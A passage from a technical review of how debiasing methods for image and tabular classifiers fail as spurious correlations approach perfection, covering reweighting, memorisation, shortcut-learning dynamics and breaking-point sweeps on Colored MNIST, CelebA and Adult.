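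Conflicting examples are plentiful in Colored MNIST, so scarcity does not explain the failure. Ordinary training came close to the most accurate rule for its data, and more data of the same kind would favor the same rule. It is therefore misleading to compare a collapse on Colored MNIST with a collapse on digits that have clean labels and a conflict share of 0.5%.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and works out examples on both sides of the threshold. With 25% label errors and an average conflict share of 15%, the best classifier follows the colour, because the recorded label matches the colour in 65% of the cases where digit and colour disagree. With 10% label errors and an average conflict share of 22.5%, the best classifier follows the digit. Colour still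 affects its confidence, which is 97% when the two bits agree and 72% when they disagree. A classifier can therefore be as accurate as one that ignores the attribute even though its predicted probabilities depend heavily on that attribute.

The only sign in the training data that a feature is the intended one is how well it predicts the label, and label errors can make an unintended feature predict it better. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) uses this idea in a proof. In one family of distributions, the intended feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a second feature can be anything from perfectly aligned with the label to perfectly reversed. Of the 16 possible classifiers on two binary features, only the one that follows the intended feature beats chance at both extremes. A second family swaps the two features' roles, so no classifier beats chance on every distribution in both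 families. If both features agree with the label 90% of the time in training, the training data look the same whichever family they come from.

All this assumes that the colour follows the recorded label, including its errors. If the colour instead follows the true digit, and annotators' mistakes don't depend on colour, colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known. The best classifier then follows the digit, as long as some digits have the unusual colour. Mislabelled images also count as conflicting in this case, so the measured conflict share can't fall below η.

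Which case applies depends on how the errors arise. Annotators who cannot make out the hair in a dark photograph and guess from the person's sex make errors that correlate with the attribute. D'Amour and colleagues give a medical example, in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image does not show, so the most accurate classifier for such images must use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure rather than an underspecified one, because the training data favour the wrong rule.

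Balancing the data removes the threshold if attribute labels are available. After reweighting, colour no longer predicts the recorded label, and the best classifier follows the digit at any ε above zero. This again assumes unlimited data.

### Few conflicting examples with large weights

To balance a binary dataset, each conflicting example needs (1 − ε)/ε times the weight of an aligned one. At ε = 0.5% that is 0.995/0.005 = 199. The reweighted average is correct in expectation, but a handful of examples now determines half of it. One way to express the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance. For n examples with weights w it is

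$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = 4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,n,$$

if individual losses vary equally in both groups.

| Conflict share ε | Conflicting examples in 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 500 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 396 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 199 |

The two 199s in the last row are a coincidence of the dataset's size. With 50 conflicting examples, each one accounts for 2% of the conflicting half of the loss. If a fixed classifier's true error rate on conflicting examples is 20%, an estimate from 50 of them has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. This problem shrinks as the dataset grows, unlike the ambiguity when the correlation is perfect. A million examples with the same proportion of conflicting ones would include 5,000 of them.

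Random label errors make debiasing harder. If 50 of 10,000 coloured digits truly have the unusual colour, and annotators mislabel 1% of all images regardless of colour, about 149 images will appear to have the wrong colour for their label. About 100 of those will be ordinary images with the wrong label. Balancing increases the weight of these mistakes as well as that of the real exceptions. With unlimited data, a model would still learn to classify by digit, because the correct label keeps the larger total weight for every pairing of digit and colour. But a network that fits each of the 149 images individually will learn about twice as many mistakes as exceptions.

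### Memorisation by large networks

Large weights on training examples matter only while the network still makes errors on those examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on CelebA with weights that balanced the four groups. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The large networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though their average error fell. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted the training data perfectly.

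Part of the explanation is that the weights stop having any effect. When a model can fit every example, training drives the loss towards zero by pushing all scores further to the correct side. The distance to the correct side is the margin, m, and for large margins the loss on an example is roughly e^(−m). Since

$$199\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-5.3)},$$

a weight of 199 does no more than a reduction of the margin by 5.3 would, and the margins keep growing without limit. For linear models the result is exact. If a linear rule can separate the training data, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the max-margin classifier, the one with the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest example, whatever the weights. This also fits the earlier finding that group DRO helped on CelebA only with a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

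The max-margin classifier is the one that fits all the data with the smallest weights, and Sagawa and colleagues show why this can favour the attribute. In their model, each example has a noisy intended feature, a much cleaner attribute feature and many random features that are useful only for memorising individual examples. A classifier that relies on the attribute has to memorise the conflicting examples, while one that relies on the intended feature has to memorise every example for which noise makes that feature misleading. With the mildest noise their theorem allows, the intended feature alone is wrong for 16% of examples. In a dataset of 200,100 examples, 100 of them conflicting, relying on the intended feature therefore means memorising roughly 32,000 examples instead of 100.

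"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that if the conflict share is at most 1 in 2,001 and there are enough random features, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, with high probability. Without the random features, a reweighted model at the same conflict share gets less than a quarter wrong in the limit of unlimited data. The theorem assumes a very strong correlation, but the same pattern appeared in simulations with a conflict share of 10%. There, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. The pattern disappeared when the groups were balanced.

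If the number of aligned examples to memorise is the problem, discarding most of them should help. On CelebA, cutting every group to the size of the smallest left about 5,500 photographs, 3.4% of the total. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Both methods balance the groups, but only discarding data changes what a large network can most easily memorise. Discarding leaves little to train on when the correlation is nearly certain. With ε = 0.5%, it keeps at most 100 of 10,000 examples.

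### Reliance on the attribute without noise

The memorisation argument applies only when the intended feature is noisy, but networks also rely on the background of a photograph when the shape of the object determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore studied linear classifiers on the easiest possible tasks, in which the intended features determine the label exactly through a linear rule and the attribute takes only two values. They found two reasons why the trained classifiers still use the attribute.

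One is geometric. On handwritten digits, they observed that separating more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample includes more unusual digits. Separating the few conflicting examples by shape is therefore cheap, and separating all of the examples by shape is expensive. The classifier with the smallest weights uses colour for the aligned examples and shape mainly to correct the conflicting ones. Let r be the size of the shape weights that the conflicting examples need, divided by the size that all the examples need. With colour coded as +1 or −1, the weight on colour satisfies

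$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{colour}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If r is close to one, the upper bound forces the colour weight towards zero. As the conflicting examples disappear, r shrinks and the lower bound approaches one. Changing an example's colour shifts its score by twice the colour weight, so once r is below 1/16, the change reverses the prediction for the aligned examples closest to the boundary. The theorem assumes the growth of the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth but did not explain it.

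The other reason is statistical, and it is clearest in a dataset with just one shape feature and one colour feature, both coded ±1, where shape always equals the label. The max-margin classifier ignores colour here at any conflict share above zero, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), starting from zero weights and taking very small steps, one can solve for the margins after training time t:

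$$m_{\text{aligned}} = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-\varepsilon)t\big), \qquad m_{\text{conflicting}} = \ln\big(1 + 2\varepsilon t\big).$$

The shape weight is half the sum of these margins, and the colour weight is half their difference. At ε = 0.5%, the colour weight is 52% of the shape weight at t = 1,000 and still 22% at t = 1,000,000. At ε = 10%, it is 17% and 8% at the same values of t. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version, in which this ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

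In this small example, however, the conflicting margin is positive from the start of training, so the classifier never gets a conflicting example wrong. Its reliance on colour would do harm only if colours were more intense in testing than in training. To test for the statistical effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images and copied the aligned ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add nothing new to memorise, so the geometry stays the same. Even so, networks trained on the copied data were more vulnerable to changes in the attribute, on both digits and small photographs.

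Later work has qualified both accounts. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on points in a plane. When a straight line separated the labels, ordinary training was robust until about 99% of the training points came from the correlated version of the data. Larger networks relied less on the misleading variable when the correct boundary was complicated, and more when the classes overlapped and few points broke the correlation. Size therefore seems to hurt mainly when the intended feature is noisy, a condition that Sagawa and colleagues' theorem assumes. The 99% figure comes from two-dimensional toy data, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

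*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reducing reliance on the misleading feature and reducing test loss on data with the same correlation. On such data, relying on the feature can improve performance, so choosing the regularisation strength by validation on biased data can favour a model that relies on it.

### Training dynamics with a simple shortcut

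A common suspicion is that networks learn the attribute first because it is simpler, and then never learn the rule that determines the label. Linear models cannot represent this, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a version of it for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction ε of examples (λ in the paper). The network can read the shortcut directly from this one number. The remaining numbers are random.

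They train both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's output weight and its weight on the shortcut come to have the same sign, so that every neuron pushes the prediction towards the shortcut.
2. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal grow too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's predictions are simply the shortcut.
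3. In the last phase, which takes up most of the training, the shortcut's growth slows down and the signal barely grows. The network already classifies the aligned examples confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning.

The theorem assumes that ε is much smaller than 1/log d. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, so its accuracy on a balanced test tends to 50%. This happens after about as many training steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut.

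The condition on ε comes from the last phase. Let γ be the average margin on aligned examples. Conflicting examples have about the same margin on the wrong side. In each step, a neuron's weight w on the shortcut changes by approximately

$$\Delta w \approx (\text{learning rate}) \times w \times \big(1 - \varepsilon - \psi(\gamma)\big), \qquad \psi(\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The bracket is (1 − ε)(1 − ψ(γ)), from the aligned examples, which strengthen the shortcut, minus εψ(γ), from the conflicting examples, which weaken it. As the margin γ grows, only the first term shrinks. By the end of training, γ is about log log d and 1 − ψ(γ) is about 1/log d, so the shortcut keeps growing throughout training only if ε is smaller than about 1/log d. The first two phases do not need this condition.

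The order in which the network learns is enough to produce the failure, and none of the earlier explanations applies. The labels have no errors, and XOR fits the data better than the shortcut at any ε above zero. Every batch consists of fresh examples, which rules out memorisation. Conflicting examples need not be scarce in absolute terms either. The proof requires batches of more than d log⁶ d examples. At ε = 1/log² d, which satisfies the condition for large d, each batch therefore has more than d log⁴ d conflicting examples.

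A proof about a two-layer model can establish that this mechanism exists, but it cannot predict the conflict share at which a deep image network will fail. The condition describes what happens as d grows and gives no cut-off for any particular d. The proof assumes that inputs are ±1, that there is one signal and one shortcut, and that no example is reused, whereas image networks train on the same photographs many times. XOR is also an extreme choice of signal because no single input correlates with the label, while many individual pixels correlate somewhat with the digit an image shows. The theorem covers only ordinary training, not debiasing methods.

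If ε stays constant as d grows, the shortcut eventually stops growing. Pull and push are equal at the margin

$$\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is the logarithm of the weight that balancing would give each conflicting example. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar start the shortcut at this equilibrium and find that the signal then grows exponentially at the rate 2ε(1 − ε)γ*, until it overtakes the shortcut. For a signal that starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times:

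| Conflict share ε | Equilibrium margin γ* | Growth rate of the signal | Time to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.280 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.5% | 5.29 | 0.053 | 147 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The calculation ignores the signal's effect on the margins and the interaction between neurons, so the times are useful mainly for comparing conflict shares. Reducing the conflict share from 10% to 0.5% makes learning take eight times as long. Learning is possible at any share above zero, but a training run of fixed length will make it look impossible below some threshold.

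Their simulations with 100 inputs support the same conclusion. At ε = 10%, the shortcut dominated and the signal remained suppressed. At larger values of ε, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut, and the network then classified both kinds of example correctly. There is still no proof for the full network at constant ε.

The phases also affect when JTT should collect its initial network's mistakes. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the network has to complete the first two phases before then, since earlier mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut. At a constant ε, JTT would also have to collect the mistakes before the network learns XOR, because after that the network no longer gets the conflicting examples wrong.

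## Sweeps to a perfect correlation on coloured digits, faces and income records

The proofs show why debiasing gets harder as conflicting examples disappear, but not the share of conflicting examples below which debiasing stops helping a real image network. Finding that share requires training the same methods repeatedly while changing only the strength of the correlation. Li and colleagues ran three such sweeps, on coloured digits, celebrity faces and census records, and continued each until the attribute completely determined the label.

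### Coloured digits

The digits follow the method of Kim and colleagues, who tested seven colour variances from 0.02 (strongest bias) to 0.05. Later papers kept this range. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) used the same seven values, and Zhu and colleagues copied their competitors' results from the original papers instead of retraining the methods. Li and colleagues point out that none of the papers they examined justified stopping at 0.02.

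They extended the sweep to zero in steps of 0.001 and trained four methods at 27 variances, 15 times each. Three of the methods, LNL, BackMI and CSAD, estimate and penalise the attribute information in the representation. The fourth, EnD (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021), pushes apart the features of images that share a colour. All four methods and the baseline used the same small network, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in random colours.

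At variances of 0.02 and above, all four methods clearly beat the baseline, and their accuracy changed little with the variance. Below 0.02, accuracy fell steeply. At zero, where every digit has exactly one colour, all the methods were close to chance, which is 10% for ten digits.

Variance is an awkward scale for the strength of a correlation. Suppose each colour channel runs from 0 to 1 and two digits have mean colours a distance d apart. If σ is the standard deviation, the share of one digit's images whose colour lands closer to the other digit's mean is

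$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a pair of similar colours and a pair of more distinct ones, the formula gives these shares of misleading images:

| Colour variance σ² | Mean colours 0.25 apart | Mean colours 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 19% | 3.9% |
| 0.012 | 13% | 1.1% |
| 0.007 | 6.8% | 0.14% |
| 0.002 | 0.26% | practically 0 |
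| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal steps in variance therefore do not produce equal changes in bias. Colour becomes almost perfect evidence for the distinct pair well before the variance reaches zero, while about one image in 15 is still misleading for the similar pair at a variance of 0.007. The strength of the bias at a given variance depends on how far apart all ten colours are.

### The breaking point

Li and colleagues define a method's breaking point as the weakest correlation at which it is no longer significantly better than the baseline. They locate it with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions instead of two averages. Let F(x) be the share of training runs that reach an accuracy of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap

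$$D = \max_x \big[F_{\text{method}}(x) - F_{\text{baseline}}(x)\big],$$

which is large if the method often scores low where the baseline seldom does. The null hypothesis is that the method is better than the baseline. The breaking point is the largest colour variance at which the test rejects this hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.05.

| Method | Breaking point | p-value there | p-value one step higher |
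|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.723 |
| BackMI | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.540 |
| LNL | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.436 |
| EnD | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.999 |

LNL and EnD perform almost identically at the moderate variances usually tested, but at a variance of 0.011, the p-value is 0.990 for LNL and 0.018 for EnD.

The test starts from the assumption that a method is better than the baseline and looks for evidence against that, whereas researchers normally start by assuming that a new method is no better. A method that only ties with the baseline will therefore usually pass. This biases the breaking points in the methods' favour, though probably not by much, because every p-value reaches at least 0.96 within two steps of the breaking point.

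A rejection is also evidence that the method is worse than the baseline, not that the two are equal. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe performance at the breaking point as "statistically similar" to the baseline, but the caption of their p-value table reads "close to or worse than". If the methods had tied with the baseline, the p-values would be scattered between 0 and 1, but all 34 values from the breaking points down to zero variance are below 0.05.

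The p-values themselves are hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. With 15 runs on each side, D can only be a multiple of 1/15, so the test has only 16 possible results. If D = k/15, the exact p-value is

$$p = \binom{30}{15+k}\Big/\binom{30}{15}.$$

If the test compared 15 accuracies with 15 others, it could produce only two values between 0.01 and 0.05, which are 0.013 and 0.038. The table contains 18 different values in that range, so the test cannot have made that comparison. The steep fall in accuracy does not depend on the test, but the breaking points are best treated as approximate.

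Debiasing can also do worse than no debiasing in other settings. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that on UrbanCars, a set of car images, most methods were less accurate on the worst group than a plain linear classifier trained on the same features, which came from a pretrained image network. A sweep that records only whether a method still beats the baseline would not distinguish a useless method from a harmful one.

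### How the face and income sweeps work

For the faces, the task is again to predict blond hair in CelebA, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing every conflicting photograph from the original 162,770 leaves 89,754 and makes H(Y|A) zero. Li and colleagues built 16 training sets between these two sets by keeping all 89,754 aligned photographs and varying only the number of conflicting ones, so the training set grows by 81% over the sweep.

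*SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, describes how the sets are built. Up to an H(Y|A) of 0.13 nats, each set contains equal numbers of blond men and non-blond women. These numbers increase in steps of a tenth of the maximum, which is 1,387 of each because there are only 1,387 blond men. Beyond 0.13 nats, the conflicting photographs come from the full pool of 73,016, without equalising the sexes.

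Total size grows by only about 3% in the first part, which matters little. The change of recipe is a bigger problem. The last set before the change contains all 1,387 blond men. The next set, a random tenth of the full pool, contains only about 139 of them, along with some 7,160 non-blond women. Yet H(Y|A) rises from 0.13 to about 0.18 nats, which counts as a weaker bias on the scale of the sweep, even though nine tenths of the blond men are gone.

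The income records come from Adult, again with sex as the protected attribute. Li and colleagues started from a balanced set of 7,076 records, with H(Y|A) at its maximum of 0.69 nats. For the extreme set, they replaced the conflicting half with the same number of aligned records. They also kept the total at 7,076 in the 11 intermediate sets, so each added conflicting record replaces an aligned one. This avoids the change in size, but Li and colleagues report steps of 10%. If these are percentages of the 3,538 conflicting records in the balanced set, the first step raises the conflict share from 0 to 5%, with no data in between.

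The experiments on CelebA and Adult compared six methods: LNL, EnD, CSAD, LfF, domain-independent training and BCL. BCL, by Hong and Yang (2021), pulls together the features of examples that share a label but differ in the protected attribute. Results are averages over 5 runs on CelebA and 25 on Adult.

The methods' own settings, such as the weight of the attribute penalty, came from the original papers, where they had been chosen for weaker correlations. All experiments used the same learning rate, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) found that the learning rate strongly affects how well debiasing works, and selected it before tuning anything else. The sweeps therefore show how the published versions behave under strong bias, and better tuning might move the breaking points.

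### Results without conflicting examples

At the extreme, Li and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.1 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
| LNL | 64.8 | 29.7 | 50.1 | 0.4 |
| Domain-independent | 66.8 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 0.7 |
| LfF | 64.4 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 0.8 |
| EnD | 66.5 | 31.3 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
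| CSAD | 63.2 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1.4 |
| BCL | 65.3 | 33.4 | 50.8 | 0.5 |

On Adult, every method predicts sex almost perfectly and income not at all. On CelebA, the baseline classifies 98.3% of the aligned photographs correctly, but only a third of the conflicting ones. Its predictions match the person's sex in the other two thirds, so it has learned mostly to recognise sex, but also something about hair.

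No method improves much on the baseline, and several do worse. On the conflicting photographs, LNL and CSAD are more than four percentage points below it. The test set has only 180 photographs in each of the four groups, so one photograph changes the conflicting score by 0.28 points. The standard deviations that Li and colleagues report cover only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the small test set.

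A few of the figures are also inconsistent. Half of the balanced test set consists of the conflicting photographs. EnD gets 31.3% of those right, so it can score at most 65.7% overall, even if it gets everything in the other half right, but its reported score is 66.5%. Three of the Adult results also exceed their possible maximum, by up to 0.6 points. Differences of less than one point in the table, including the apparent lead of domain-independent training, therefore mean little.

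Methods that don't try to remove the attribute also fail. In further tests on blond hair by Li and colleagues, group DRO scored 63.8% on the balanced test. Without conflicting examples, two of its four groups are empty, so it can only balance its loss between blond women and non-blond men. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) proposes recombining features from different images to create conflicting examples. This method reached 65.9%.

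Four methods that generate additional images, including the latent-space method of Ramaswamy and colleagues, scored between 63.4% and 66.8% at the extreme. After training on the original data, they scored 82.7% to 88.8%, compared with 75.9% for the baseline. On conflicting photographs, they improved on the baseline by 27 to 33 points with the original data but did not improve on it at the extreme. Li and colleagues suggest that some of these methods failed because they learn to change an image from one group into another, which requires examples of both groups, and one group is empty at the extreme.

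### Twenty-three labels besides hair colour

Blond hair is a single task, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison at both ends of the range for 23 CelebA labels, including blond hair, that they class as unrelated to sex. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Extreme, balanced | Extreme, conflicting | Original data, balanced | Original data, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
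| Baseline | 59.0 | 21.5 | 78.1 | 71.9 |
| LNL | 55.8 | 18.8 | 78.4 | 75.0 |
| Domain-independent | 59.7 | 22.0 | 80.8 | 76.5 |
| LfF | 56.1 | 20.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| EnD | 58.3 | 20.5 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
| CSAD | 54.7 | 18.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| BCL | 59.3 | 22.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |

With the original data, all six methods beat the baseline, by 0.3 to 3.1 points on the balanced test and by 3 to 6 points on conflicting photographs. At the extreme, four of them score below the baseline on both tests, and the other two beat it by less than one point. CSAD, which had the best breaking point on digits, has the lowest balanced accuracy here.

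The averages hide large differences between the labels. These are the baseline's results on a few of them at the extreme:

| Label | Balanced | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| Wearing a hat | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Smiling | 61.5% | 24.8% |
| Pointy nose | 52.2% | 5.5% |

In the training set for eyeglasses, wearing glasses coincides completely with sex, yet the ordinary network learned to recognise glasses. When trained to recognise pointy noses, it learned sex instead. The strength of the correlation can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both cases. The likely explanation is Nam and colleagues' condition that a network learns the protected attribute instead of the label only if the attribute is easier to learn. Glasses are easy to see, but whether a nose counts as pointy is partly a matter of opinion.

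A perfect correlation therefore does not always ruin a classifier. The network relies on whichever feature is easiest to learn, and none of the six methods did much to change which one it used. Their accuracies on examples that conflict with the correlation ranged from 87.7% to 91.0% for eyeglasses and from 2.9% to 6.1% for pointy noses.

### How many conflicting examples the methods need

On faces, Li and colleagues report breaking points in H(Y|A). Their recipe makes it possible to work out how many conflicting photographs each value corresponds to, and the counts reproduce the reported entropies:

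| Method | Breaking point (nats) | Blond men and non-blond women | Conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD, LfF, BCL, domain-independent | 0.0204 | 138 of each | 0.3% |
| LNL | 0.0365 | 277 of each | 0.6% |
| EnD | 0.0642 | 554 of each | 1.2% |

Four methods share the lowest value because it is the first step above zero, and the sweep has no finer steps to separate them. At the next step, with 554 conflicting photographs among about 90,000, all four already pass the test. CSAD, LNL and EnD rank in the same order as on the digits, which is some evidence that the order is not specific to one dataset. However, each setting has only five runs, and the test again assumes that the method is better until the data contradict it.

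Five of the six methods still passed when 99% of the examples were aligned, which is a strong bias by most standards. This qualifies the main conclusion of Li and colleagues, who write that existing methods work only when the bias is "relatively weak". On faces, the collapse occurs in a narrow range close to a perfect correlation. The counts suggest that a few hundred exceptions can be enough for the methods to work, but the sweep cannot show whether the number or the share of exceptions matters, because the number of aligned photographs never changes.

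The area under each accuracy curve summarises accuracy over the whole range. Li and colleagues give an area of 17.5 for random guessing on CelebA, which is 50% times a range of 0.35 nats. Dividing the other CelebA areas by 0.35 gives average accuracies. For Adult, the range is 0.68 nats.

| Test | Baseline area | Baseline average | Methods' areas | Methods' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, balanced | 24.67 | 70% | 26.79–27.82 | 77–79% |
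| CelebA, conflicting | 17.18 | 49% | 21.42–23.81 | 61–68% |
| Adult, balanced | 46.36 | 68% | 47.58–48.57 | 70–71% |
| Adult, conflicting | 27.38 | 40% | 30.10–31.64 | 44–47% |

Averaged over the full range, debiasing gains 6 to 9 points on the balanced face test but only 2 or 3 on income. These averages are a poor guide to results near perfect correlation, because all the breaking points in the CelebA sweep fall within less than a fifth of its range.

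### Three phases of attribute removal

Li and colleagues also tracked I(Z;A), the information about sex in the representation, and divide the sweep into three phases. They describe them in order of weakening bias:

1. From the extreme to the breaking point, the methods leave about as much information about sex in the representation as the baseline does.
2. Around the breaking point, I(Z;A) starts to fall below the baseline's.
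3. Beyond it, I(Z;A) falls further while accuracy approaches its best value.

They explain the first phase by the trade-off from their information bound, in which training favours accuracy over removing the attribute. Once H(Y|A) is large enough, the conflict eases and the penalty can take effect. Finally, the data allow the network to distinguish the label from the attribute, so accuracy and removal no longer compete.

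The phases would look much the same for a simpler reason. Li and colleagues measure I(Z;A) on the training set. When that set has no conflicting photographs, hair colour and sex are the same variable in it, so a network that recognises only hair and one that recognises only sex both have 0.57 nats of information about sex, its full entropy there. Any method that fits its training data must therefore score about 0.57, and the six scored 0.55 to 0.57, so this result cannot show whether a network relies on sex.

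As conflicting photographs are added, the figure for a perfect hair classifier falls even without any penalty. It is about 0.44 nats where the recipe changes and 0.06 on the original data. A method that switched from using sex to using hair once it had enough conflicting photographs to learn from would also match the baseline first and fall below it later. In that case, the limiting factor would be the number of conflicting photographs, and no trade-off would be necessary.

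Two experiments could help separate the explanations. If the weight on accuracy is the cause, raising the weight of the attribute penalty near perfect correlation should move the phases. If the number of conflicting examples is the cause, enlarging the dataset while keeping their share constant should move the breaking point. The sweeps include neither experiment, since they use the published weights and a fixed number of aligned photographs.

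The information is estimated with the same kind of neural network that BackMI uses, and a weak estimator will underestimate it. At the extreme on CelebA, Li and colleagues interpret reductions of 0.01 or 0.02 nats as a sign that removing more of the attribute lowers accuracy. This pattern could easily be noise, because LNL's estimate alone has a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs, and LfF lost accuracy with no reduction.

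The reductions over the whole range are larger. On CelebA, the area under the curve for I(Z;A) was 0.15 for the baseline and 0.11 to 0.12 for the methods. On Adult, it was 0.38 for the baseline and 0.32 to 0.34 for the methods. A representation that recorded only the correct income would have an area of about 0.24 on Adult, so on these estimates the methods removed less than half of the avoidable information.

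### Other experiments at the extreme

Before these sweeps, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) used the same three datasets with varying degrees of bias in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*. They reported that LNL works under mild bias but is not robust across the range. They argued that when label and attribute are nearly indistinguishable, removing one inevitably removes the other. Their own solution relies on additional data from outside the biased set. LNL's failure therefore has independent support, although no other group appears to have repeated the full sweep with all the methods.

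Some later work comes close to a perfect correlation without reaching it. *BAdd* (2024) tests its method on digits with up to 99.9% of the training images aligned, which still leaves one exception in a thousand, and reports its clearest improvement at that level. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) defines an attribute as spurious if H(Y|A) is approximately zero. By that definition, sex would not be a spurious attribute for blond hair in the original CelebA data.

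Two experiments did find improvements without any conflicting examples. One, by Li and colleagues themselves, used photographs from IMDB, with sex as the label and age as the protected attribute. One training set contained only women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and its test set contained only women of 40 or over and men under 30. The baseline scored 59.9%, and five debiasing methods scored 63.7% to 70.4%. When the training and test sets were swapped, the baseline scored 57.8%, and four of the five methods beat it by 6 to 12 points.

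Li and colleagues attribute this to age being hard to see in the photographs, which makes it a weak shortcut. They also note that the age labels are noisy. A woman of 45 recorded as 25 would be a hidden conflicting example, so the correlation may be perfect in the labels but not in the faces.

The other experiment is by Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, who aimed for the case where every training image is biased. Their method has four steps:

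1. A generative network learns to compress images into a code and to reconstruct them.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from the code. Because it is simple, it relies on the easiest signal, such as colour.
3. The method changes each code until this classifier is as uncertain as possible, then turns the code back into an image. Ideally the digit keeps its shape but loses its telltale colour.
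4. An ordinary classifier trains on the altered images.

Darlow and colleagues report gains of 76% on digits with coloured backgrounds, 35% on coloured digits, and 8% on small photographs with artificial distortions. The gain is largest with coloured backgrounds, where colour and shape occupy different parts of the image and are easiest to separate.

This is consistent with the information bound, which applies only to the biased data, because the method also uses outside knowledge that the easiest signal is the unwanted one. Darlow and colleagues show how strong such a signal can be by marking the class of each training digit with a single pixel. After 230 training steps, that pixel dominated learning, and test accuracy was no better than chance. If the label were easier to learn than the attribute, as when the label is eyeglasses and the attribute is sex, the same procedure would tend to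 erase the glasses.

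## Sweeps over the share of examples that break the correlation

Most debiasing papers test a few values of the conflict share, usually 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, but do not test a perfect correlation. This convention goes back to Nam and colleagues, who tested LfF this way.

### The original sweep

Nam and colleagues used two datasets. Colored MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits has its own colour, and a conflicting image shows its digit in one of the other nine colours. Corrupted CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, and each kind usually has its own type of corruption, such as snow or fog.

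LfF updates two networks together on each batch of images, one biased and one debiased. The debiased network is trained with more weight on images for which only the biased network has a high loss. To keep the first network biased, LfF trains it with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.01 keeps 4%. The biased network therefore learns very little from images whose colour points to the wrong digit.

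| Conflict share | Digits, baseline | Digits, LfF | Gain (points) | Photographs, baseline | Photographs, LfF | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 8 | 45.2% | 60.0% | 15 |
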